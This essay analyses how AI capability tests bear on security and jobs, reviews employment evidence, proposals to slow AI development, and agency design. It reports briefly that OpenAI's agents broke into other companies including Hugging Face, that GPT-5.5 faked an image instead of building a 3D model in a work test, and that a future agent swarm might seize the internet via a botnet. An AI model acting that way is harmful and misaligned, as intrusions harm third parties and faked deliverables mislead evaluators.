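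Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a profession from end to end. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tried to get closer by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. In October the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 per cent, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported. Newer versions of both were among six models in a later test, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and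 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

This kind of test is probably the most informative about employment, but it is the hardest to extend to other occupations. Epoch knows what its own employees do and what counts as good work there. A government that wanted the same information about 800 occupations would need people who know each one that well.

### Why software tests bear on both effects

Some tests that officials would run for security reasons also provide information about jobs. METR's task collection includes both cybersecurity and software engineering because they draw on many of the same skills. An agent breaking into a network has to read unfamiliar code, try something, notice that it has failed and try something else, much as a programmer does when fixing an old payroll system. Tests of autonomy, meaning how long an AI agent can work without help, are also relevant to both security and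 jobs. An agent that can't stay on task for more than ten minutes cannot carry out a long intrusion or take over a long work assignment.

Developers advertise cyber and workplace abilities together. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* described the model as a leader in cybersecurity, software engineering and professional work, and reported a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark. When every strong model scores close to the maximum, a test can no longer show which is more dangerous or which is the better programmer.

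The same result can, however, mean different things for security and employment. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a certain kind of task. An attacker can often keep trying until something works. If the attempts were independent, at least one in five would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. METR finds that models fail at some tasks every time, so the true figure would be lower. An employer who gets a wrong answer half the time has to pay someone to find the errors, and may be better off without the model. A score that is alarming for security could therefore mean very little for employment, and officials could not use one threshold for both.

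The overlap is also limited to certain occupations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so developers can train models on them with less human help. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. Security tests may therefore give the Labor Department useful information about programmers but much less about nurses, teachers or salespeople.

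### What has happened to employment so far

If better models quickly led to job losses, the losses should be visible by now in the occupations most exposed to AI. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at firms that remained in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do or speed up.

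The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

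Most of the difference came from slower hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs at a higher rate than before, so layoff notices would not record this kind of change. Base pay did not adjust the way employment did.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates shrank the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to nine. Something other than AI may have hurt the job market for graduates. It could also be that AI is good at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Some occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic,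 and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. The economists combined the payroll data with records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, classified by whether users asked it to do a task outright or to help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed over whole tasks, but employment was flat or rising where users mostly asked for help, especially for experienced workers. A general slump in graduate hiring would not obviously produce that pattern.

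Danish evidence is less worrying. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, which is close to what Liya Palagashvili proposed to the Senate for American firms. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the chatbots appeared. By December 2024 the difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects of more than 2 per cent.

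Low adoption does not explain this, since most employers in these occupations had some kind of chatbot initiative. At workplaces that encouraged use, supplied the tools and offered training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85 per cent of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as reviewing what the AI had written. A firm can therefore use a lot of AI before its payroll changes.

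Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, like the one in the United States. The decline was no steeper at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at firms that did not. This weakens the case that AI caused the American decline, because one would expect the firms using it to cut back first.

The Danish result is not decisive, for two reasons. The employment records end in December 2024, when people mostly used chatbots to draft and summarise, and models can now complete software tasks that take a person more than a day. Comparing firms can also miss effects that spread across a whole market. If a firm without AI stops hiring because it expects to buy AI next year, or because a competitor using AI has taken its customers, the study counts that lost hiring among the non-adopters, and the comparison understates the harm from AI.

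Other recent studies have mixed results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Tucker (2026), who found patterns consistent with theirs in US government records, and Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard cite Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who found that generative AI was widely used in firms but that its perceived effect on employment was small.

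AI seems more likely than not to have reduced the number of openings for young people in some occupations, but nobody has shown that it has reduced employment as a whole. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, with data on millions of workers, economists still disagree about the size and cause of the effect on young people. Officials would have a month to predict an unreleased model's effect on jobs, before there was any effect to measure.

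### What officials could do with the results

The payroll study suggests how well a work test could identify the occupations to watch. The exposure ratings it used resemble the results of such a test because they describe what a language model could do, not what employers have done with it. Early-career employment rose in only about 30 per cent of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60 per cent of the least exposed fifth. The ratings were therefore useful, though anyone who had used them to predict a fall in every highly exposed occupation would have been wrong about three times in ten. They would have been almost no help in predicting employment changes for workers over 35.

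An error rate like that is acceptable for deciding which occupations to watch, because a false alarm would only lead to a few extra survey questions. The Labor Department could use test results to choose which occupations to survey more often, and economists could check what happened using payroll data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by occupation and experience using ADP's records. If a new model did much better than the last one at, say, preparing insurance claims, statisticians could track the hiring of junior claims staff from that month on.

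Timing would be a problem only for some of the tests. METR says measuring a model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a software test could fit into a 30-day review. Tests of broader work take longer because people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, while the human judges had given it 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in three dimensions, and a judge had to open the underlying file to notice.

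There may be little need to test models before release in any case. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improved gradually at many tasks, rather than suddenly at a narrow set. If that continues, the Labor Department could test public models twice a year and miss very little. Early access would be more valuable if AI's abilities jumped suddenly.

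Some of the most useful information does not exist before release. Whether people handed tasks over to AI or asked it for help distinguished the occupations where young people's employment fell from those where it did not. The economists could tell these two kinds of use apart only because they had records of real conversations. A test can show that a model is able to write a market-research report, but not whether firms will have it write the whole report or use it to check a researcher's draft.

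A pass mark for employment would need far more precision than any of these tests offers. In the example of the market researchers, a score of 60 per cent was followed by a loss of 28,000 jobs in one case and a gain of 20,000 in the other. A regulator who blocked every model scoring above 50 per cent would prevent both. Setting a separate mark for each occupation would not help, because the regulator would still not know what clients were going to buy. Blocking a model would also save few jobs if firms could already buy others like it.

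Officials could still use a score to trigger action, as long as a mistake would do little harm. For example, if a model scores much higher than earlier models on a benchmark for an occupation, a rule could require the Labor Department to survey employers in that field six months after the model's release and publish the results.

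## Whether slowing AI development would serve both goals

A government can slow AI down without predicting a model's effect on jobs. Slower progress might help by giving banks time to patch their software and workers time to find other jobs. Support for slowing AI grew during 2026, though most people who proposed it were thinking about security.

### The proposals and their reasons

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that the letter is a single sentence with more than 1,290 signatures. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. The signatories wanted the tools to be available "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than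 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins at other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI endorsed it because the company believes AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world has to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without preparation, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. These arguments are about keeping control of a fast-moving technology and do not depend on job losses, although a government with the tools to slow development could also use them in response to job losses.

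Amodei (2026) goes further and calls for a slowdown now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks but gives two other reasons for slowing. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

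The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit on self-improvement. The law would also let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Amodei names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as the harms that make careful development important.

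The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

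This rule would let a developer sell its new model from the first day of the wait. An insurer could buy it that day and start replacing claims staff with it. Any benefit for workers would come from the delay to later models.

Amodei, the chief executive who most prominently supports slowing AI, has proposed other tools for workers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory security tests and, in a separate economic framework, for wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. He therefore does not rely on a slowdown to protect jobs.

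Senator Bernie Sanders connects the two goals. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to pause the building and upgrading of AI data centres. The findings in the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, quote Elon Musk predicting that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and comparing AI to "summoning the demon". According to Engadget's *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce a bill to pause US data center construction*, Ocasio-Cortez also told reporters that AI had caused more than 54,000 layoffs the year before. American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss that many people in less than two days, though the figure would not include jobs that employers never filled.

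The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez's office announced in June (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), calls for legislation on AI's economic, environmental and safety impacts. Both versions use the delay to make Congress write other rules.

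Sanders's later proposals put more weight on safety. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules were in place, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he was concerned about job security and the economy but worried most about the future of humanity. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency. But Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that Sanders will have the support of a Senate majority when he tries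 again in January.

### Tinbergen's rule

In *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), the economist Jan Tinbergen studied how many policies a government needs to reach its goals. He wrote the problem as a set of equations in which the targets are fixed numbers and the policy instruments are the unknowns. His rule is that reaching several independent fixed targets generally takes at least as many independent instruments.

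Suppose a government wants to remove 12 units of security harm and 10 units of labour harm. Each month of delay removes 3 units of security harm and 1 unit of labour harm. If *m* is the number of months, the government needs

3*m* = 12 and *m* = 10.

The first equation requires a delay of four months and the second a delay of ten, so no single delay meets both targets exactly.

Now add worker insurance. Each step of it, such as a rise in benefits, removes 2 units of labour harm and has no effect on security. If *w* is the number of steps, the equations become

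3*m* = 12 and *m* + 2*w* = 10.

Four months of delay meet the security target and also remove 4 units of labour harm. Three steps of insurance remove the other 6.

The rule holds only "generally" because a single instrument can, by luck, meet both targets. If each month of delay removed 3 units of security harm and 2.5 of labour harm, a four-month delay would meet the targets of 12 and 10 exactly, and the government would not need insurance. Supporters of a single slowdown therefore have to show both that the speed of AI drives the two harms and that delay reduces them in roughly the proportions the government needs.

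The instruments must also be independent, meaning that they affect the two harms in different proportions. If the government also capped the computing power companies use for AI research, each step of the cap might remove 6 units of security harm and 2 of labour harm. That is the same three-to-one ratio as for delay, so any mixture of the cap and delay that removed 12 units of security harm would still remove only 4 of labour harm. A law could therefore contain several ways of slowing AI and still count as one instrument for this purpose.

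Tinbergen's rule is about fixed targets. If the government instead wants to remove at least 12 units of security harm and at least 10 of labour harm, a ten-month delay achieves both.

| Policy | Security harm removed | Labour harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four months of delay | 12 | 4 |
| Ten months of delay | 30 | 10 |
| Four months of delay and three steps of insurance | 12 | 10 |

The objection to the ten-month delay is that it avoids three steps of insurance by taking six months longer than the mixed policy. If every month of delay does the same harm, the mixed policy does less harm overall whenever a step of insurance does less harm than two months of delay. That seems likely, because delay also holds back the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, an extra six months of delay would harm some patients.

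The extra 18 units of security might still be worth having. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone would not stop at 12 units, and might choose a delay of ten months or much longer for security alone. Workers would then get more time as a side effect. The case for relying on delay alone is therefore strongest for people who already want a long pause for other reasons.

### When the effects are uncertain

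These calculations assume that the government knows what a month of delay achieves, but nobody does. The economist William Brainard showed in *Uncertainty and the Effectiveness of Policy* (1967) that uncertainty about how well instruments work is a reason to use several of them, even for a single target. The reasoning is similar to that for spreading savings across several investments.

Suppose that each month of delay removes either 0 or 2 units of labour harm, with equal chances, and that the figure is the same for every month. A ten-month delay then removes either nothing or 20 units, an average of 10. Suppose also that each step of insurance removes either 1 or 3 units, with equal chances, and that the figure is the same for every step. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, combining four months of delay with three steps of insurance removes 3, 9, 11 or 17 units, with equal chances.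 The average is still 10, but the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, drops from 10 to 5.

Five steps of insurance with no delay would do equally well, with a standard deviation of 5. Two months of delay and four steps of insurance would do slightly better, at about 4.5, so even a government that cared only about jobs would have some reason to combine delay with insurance.

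The advantage of combining a delay with insurance shrinks if both are likely to fail together. If AI improved so suddenly that a short delay hardly helped, the resulting layoffs could also overwhelm the benefit offices. Brainard's method also treats removing too much harm as equally bad as removing too little, which makes little sense for a security risk. The method supports adding insurance to a delay but does not show how long the delay should be.

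The best available estimate of the proposed wait's effects comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

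The figures measure dates rather than harm, so the longer delay for white-collar work does not necessarily mean that slowing AI helps workers more than it helps security. A few months could be very useful to researchers who are close to solving a safety problem, but much less useful to a bookkeeper who needs two years to retrain.

### What workers could do with more time

Whether delay helps workers adjust depends partly on whether it spreads job losses out or only postpones them. For example, if AI eliminates 20,000 jobs over two years in an occupation that 5,000 people retire from or leave each year, ordinary departures cover 10,000 of the cuts and employers have to lay off another 10,000 people. If the same cuts take four years, departures cover all of them and nobody is laid off. But if a pause only moves the start back by a year and the cuts still take two years, the same 10,000 layoffs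 happen a year later.

Amodei's waiting period might spread losses out somewhat, because it would apply each time a more capable model arrived. A single pause seems more likely to just delay them, especially if developers were ready to release much better models when it ended.

Slowing AI development could protect people who have jobs while leaving fewer openings for graduates, for whom the American payroll data already look worst. In the four-year version, employers avoid layoffs by not replacing the 20,000 people who leave, so there are 20,000 fewer openings for newcomers, compared with 10,000 fewer in the two-year version.

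Delay can also be an expensive way to help the people it does protect. In the earlier example of the translation agency, a five-month delay would spare the six translators $50,000 in lost pay and cost the agency about $108,000 in savings. It would be cheaper to let the agency buy the system and pay the translators $50,000, as the principle of targeting recommends.

The best argument for slowing AI development to protect workers is that nobody may pay them unemployment benefits. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei's June essay behind the economic framework, contrasts the speed of AI with the slowness of political institutions. That contrast applies to unemployment benefits at least as much as to security rules. A delay would be more valuable if governments used it to prepare the help workers will need. Amodei has also suggested that AI companies could steer their customers away from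 cutting jobs, which "may buy us some time" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

But the proposed wait of three and a half to five months would be too short for the work to be done, unless an agency used its power to lengthen the wait substantially. Senator Wyden's draft would give states until January 2028 to change how they calculate benefits, and the study of rapid assistance in the June House draft could take two years.

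A two-year pause would be long enough, but only if Congress acted. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez try to ensure this by keeping the moratorium in force until Congress passes a broader law. Data-centre companies would then have a reason to lobby for worker protections they might otherwise oppose. But they would also have a reason to lobby for a one-line repeal, which a later Congress could pass without doing anything for workers.

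### Models already on sale

Because businesses take years to adopt a new technology, much of the job displacement from today's models may not have happened yet. An insurer reorganising its claims department around a current model could carry on through a pause in the development of new ones. It might move faster, since it would no longer worry that a better model would make its new system obsolete in six months. The developer might also serve more customers with computing power it had set aside for research.

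Unlike the other proposals here, the data-centre moratorium could limit the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, because both need computing power. If demand kept growing while nobody could build or upgrade a data centre, the price of using AI would probably rise, and some employers would keep staff they would otherwise have replaced. But a hospital looking for flaws in its software would pay the higher price too, and the first businesses to give up AI would be those that gained least from it, not those that displaced the most workers. Construction workers and electricians would also lose jobs as soon as the moratorium began.

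Criminals can go on using released models during a pause too. But the attack Amodei fears most would come from agents more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face, and a pause would delay the development of such agents. It would also give researchers time to learn from current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. There is therefore good reason to expect a month of delay to do more for security than for jobs, as in the invented example, though nobody knows the true ratio.

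Supporters of a pause can answer that the worst job losses are also still to come. A model that could do nearly all white-collar work would put far more jobs at risk than today's models do, and a pause would delay it. This is a fair point, but it supports a pause more as protection against mass unemployment than as help for the translators and junior programmers who are losing work now.

### If competitors do not slow down

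Axios describes the AI companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each would gain customers by continuing while the others waited. A law that bound them all could solve this within the United States. Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

American law cannot bind developers in China, though. Critics of a pause argue that it would stunt innovation and weaken the United States against China, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). If David Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead is right, and Chinese developers keep their present pace, a four-month delay would leave a lead of two to five months. A ten-month delay would put the United States one to four months behind. In the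 invented example, the extra six months were only to help workers, so using delay instead of insurance could turn a smaller lead into a deficit.

The effect of slowing AI development on national security depends on the threat. Slowing an American company would reduce the risk from its own AI agents whatever China does. But losing the American lead in AI could increase the threat from a foreign state with better cyber weapons, and criminals might switch to foreign models. Workers could also lose some of the protection a slowdown gave them, because American employers might buy a Chinese model or lose business to foreign companies that used one.

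Amodei wants to slow China down as well. He would accept a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", but considers that unlikely. Otherwise he wants democracies to regulate the pace of their own companies while controlling exports of AI chips, acting against distillation and improving security at AI labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei endorses three bills for this purpose in his essay, including one on chip security. If Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, slower American progress would also leave them with less to copy, so the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay.

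These measures would make a short delay safer, but they are additional instruments. By Amodei's own account, slowing American companies is not enough even to meet the security goal.

Lifland thinks the plan relies too little on an agreement with China. In his view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

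Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, also wants AI companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares them to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing down a little is not enough. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per model generation would delay dangerous capabilities by 84 days, on his optimistic assumption that they are six generations away.

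The long international slowdown that Lifland wants would do more for workers than Amodei's wait, because it would give governments years to improve benefits and training and would leave employers with fewer foreign models to use. It is also much harder to achieve. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Governments would need a way to verify that others had paused, so *Pacing the Frontier* calls for work on the tools to begin before anyone needs them. A translator who loses a job to a model already on sale would need help throughout the negotiations and the pause.

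## Whether one body can carry both mandates

Whatever Congress decides about the pace of AI, someone has to run the model tests and the programmes for workers. Congress could keep these tools separate and still give them all to one agency. An agency's mandate is the goals and powers that a law or order gives it, and many mandates contain several goals. The National Park Service, for example, has to protect the parks and also let people enjoy them.

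### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use teachers' pay to illustrate the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on creative thinking, which the test does not measure. A fixed salary might work better.

Now suppose that Congress can measure how well an agency tests AI models but not how well it prepares for job losses, and that it rewards good test work with a bigger budget. In a simplified form of the model, the best strength for the reward is

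*R* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *N*).

Here *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on testing, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on preparing for job losses. The agency takes *k* units of effort away from employment work for each extra unit it puts into testing. *N* is larger when the measurements are less reliable or the agency is more averse to risk.

If *B*₁ is 10, *B*₂ is 8 and *N* is zero, the best reward for good testing is 10 when testing takes no time from employment work. The best reward falls to 6 when each extra hour of testing takes half an hour from employment work. It falls to zero when each extra hour takes an hour and a quarter, which means Congress would do best not to reward good testing. With two agencies, *k* is close to zero, because an hour that a tester spends on a model does not come out of a labour economist's week. Congress can then reward good testing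 strongly with little loss of employment work.

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this reasoning to the American government. Congress cannot pay an agency a commission, but it can cut the agency's budget or call its director to an unpleasant hearing. Biber predicts that agencies will neglect goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones, even if officials share Congress's aims. The main example is the US Forest Service, which kept favouring timber after Congress told it to balance timber with wildlife and recreation. Timber sales are easier to count than rare animals, which are hard to find. Congress shares the blame, though, because it kept asking for more timber.

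It isn't obvious which goal an AI agency would neglect, but it would probably be the labour-market one, because security testing is easier to judge. A testing team can report that it examined five models on time, and newspapers will notice if it misses a dangerous one. Nobody can score a forecast of paralegals' employment in 2030 until 2030. Although governments measure unemployment every month and nobody can count the cyberattacks that a test prevented, the unemployment rate is almost useless for judging one agency's work. The labour-market work would be particularly likely to suffer if the agency's staff had joined to test models. If Congress chose the Labor Department as the host, classified hacking tests might be neglected instead.

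Congress has split agencies when critics thought that one of their goals was getting in the way of another. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed nuclear power and also regulated its safety. In 2002 it broke up the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which served immigrants and also enforced the law against them. Security tests and help for workers rarely conflict so directly, because finding that a model can attack a power grid does not make it harder to retrain a bookkeeper. The two jobs compete mainly for staff, money and the director's attention. The case for separate agencies is therefore weaker here than it was for nuclear safety.

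### What separate agencies miss

Splitting an agency also creates problems. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how fifteen federal agencies share responsibility for food safety in the United States, with the Food and Drug Administration regulating most food and the Agriculture Department regulating meat and poultry. Government auditors found inconsistent oversight and wasted resources. Before the reforms of 2010, the five federal agencies that regulated finance left some non-bank institutions unregulated, and none was responsible for risks to the whole financial system.

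Similarly, a security agency and the Labor Department could both fail to foresee the call centres closing within three months. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, uses a formal model to show that one agency can outperform two when its tasks need close coordination, even though competing missions harm its performance.

AI security and employment policies need some coordination, but probably not much. Labour economists could use the results of the programming tests, which departments can share without merging.

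Freeman and Rossi prefer coordination to consolidation in most cases, and describe several ways to do it. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write rules together. In 2010, the two regulators of American cars issued a joint rule on fuel economy and greenhouse gases so that manufacturers could design one fleet to satisfy both. A law can also require several agencies to approve an action, which lets any one of them block it. If Congress required the Labor Department to approve each model's release, it would create a jobs test while keeping the agencies separate.

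A milder arrangement would let the Labor Department comment on the testers' plans and require the testers to reply. Biber calls this the "agency as lobbyist" model. It takes few resources, but the testers could reply without acting on the comments. The alternative is to let one agency bind another, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project might wipe out an endangered species. That has more effect but leads to lawsuits and delay.

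Congress could instead require the agency that tests AI models to consider their effects on employment itself. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and by 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter ones a year. A similar duty would give a testing agency a reason to hire labour economists. But those economists would find it as hard as anyone else to predict what employers will do with a model, so their statements could easily become a formality. A duty to share test results with the Labor Department looks more useful.

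### Foreign takeovers in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. The president can block a purchase under the 1988 Exon-Florio provision.

The provision nearly covered more than security. Congress was reacting to bids by the British financier James Goldsmith for the tyre maker Goodyear and by Japan's Fujitsu for 80 per cent of the chip maker Fairchild. Senator James Exon's original bill covered takeovers that threatened the "national security or essential commerce" of the United States, according to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006). That phrase did not mention jobs, but a big employer's survival could easily have counted as essential commerce.

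The Reagan administration objected that these words would add a strong economic component to a mainly military idea of security, and Congress removed them. Jackson (2013), in *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*, attributes President Reagan's veto of the first version of the wider trade bill partly to this phrase. Reagan's veto message gave more prominence to a requirement that employers give notice of plant closures and layoffs. That summer Congress passed the notice requirement separately, as the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, and then passed the trade bill without it. The security review and the layoff notice started in one bill and became two laws that are both still in force, so separating the two mandates does not always leave workers without protection.

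The Labor Secretary sits on CFIUS without a vote. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives the secretary "no policy role" and one task, which is to point out, when asked, any proposed condition on a deal that would break employment law. Workers matter to the review mainly as a defence resource. As of 2006, the factors in the law included whether industry had the people it needed to meet defence requirements. That factor would cover the loss of the last engineers who could build a certain missile part, but not the loss of 5,000 supermarket jobs.

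Employment has become part of the committee's reviews anyway, because Congress never defined "national security". In 1989 a critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Plans to Fortify Foreign Investment Panel Earn Praise, Scorn* warned that this would let a future administration pursue "a policy of economic nationalism". In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel under a national-security agreement. The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which lets the president veto moving jobs or production abroad and, for a period, closing plants. These promises about jobs came from a review that formally covers only security, by a committee on which the Labor Secretary has no vote.

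CFIUS most closely parallels AI oversight in how companies come forward. Most notifications to CFIUS have been voluntary, but Jackson notes that companies largely comply because the president can undo an unreported deal at any later time. Order 14409 also relies on voluntary participation, and Jeffrey Kessler's warning about export controls gives companies a similar reason to take part. However, Congress wrote the president's power to undo deals into law and has not done the same for the threat behind AI oversight.

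The parallel is much weaker for employment. CFIUS deals with a known buyer that can promise to keep a factory open, whereas an AI developer cannot promise that thousands of its customers will keep their staff. A president also has less room to add economic demands when a rule defines AI security by specific capabilities, as the June order does for cyberattack, than under the undefined phrase in the CFIUS law.

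### Unemployment as a security factor in trade law

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Unlike the CFIUS law, it requires officials to consider unemployment. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* requires them to recognise that the nation's economic welfare is closely related to its security. They must consider "any substantial unemployment", lost skills and other serious effects when deciding whether a weaker economy may impair security.

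Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the Commerce Department investigates and has up to 270 days to report. It must consult the Defense Secretary and other "appropriate officers", but the law does not name the Labor Department. The president then has 90 days to decide. Section 232 does not require anyone to check afterwards whether the restrictions saved jobs.

In January 2018 Commerce used this broad reading of security to recommend limits on steel imports. It noted in its report that steel employment had fallen by 35 per cent since 1998. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that the armed forces needed only about 3 per cent of American steel production, and doubted that imports prevented the Defense Department from getting what it needed. Trump nonetheless imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium that March.

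The economists Lydia Cox and Kadee Russ estimated in 2020 that the metal tariffs had added about 1,000 jobs in steelmaking but left American manufacturing as a whole with about 75,000 fewer jobs than it would otherwise have had. Companies that make cars, machines and appliances employ far more people than steel mills, and they had to pay more for their metal. The estimate extends a Federal Reserve study by Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, who compared industries more and less exposed to the tariffs. They found that higher costs and foreign retaliation outweighed a small employment gain from protection.

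The exact loss is uncertain. David Autor and colleagues studied the 2018 and 2019 tariffs together and found that they did not change employment in the newly protected industries, while retaliation reduced employment, mostly in farming. Neither result suggests that a security tariff would bring back many jobs.

The law's wording helps explain what went wrong. It requires officials to consider unemployment that results when imports displace American products. That includes a laid-off steelworker's job loss, but not that of a worker whose employer can no longer afford steel. The section lets officials consider other factors, such as the second worker's loss, but doesn't require them to.

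A labour clause in an AI security test could have the same fault. Officials might count the translators a model could replace and overlook the exporters who would hire more people if translation were cheaper. Congress could reduce the problem by telling officials to consider gains as well as losses, but they would then need a forecast of the whole labour market.

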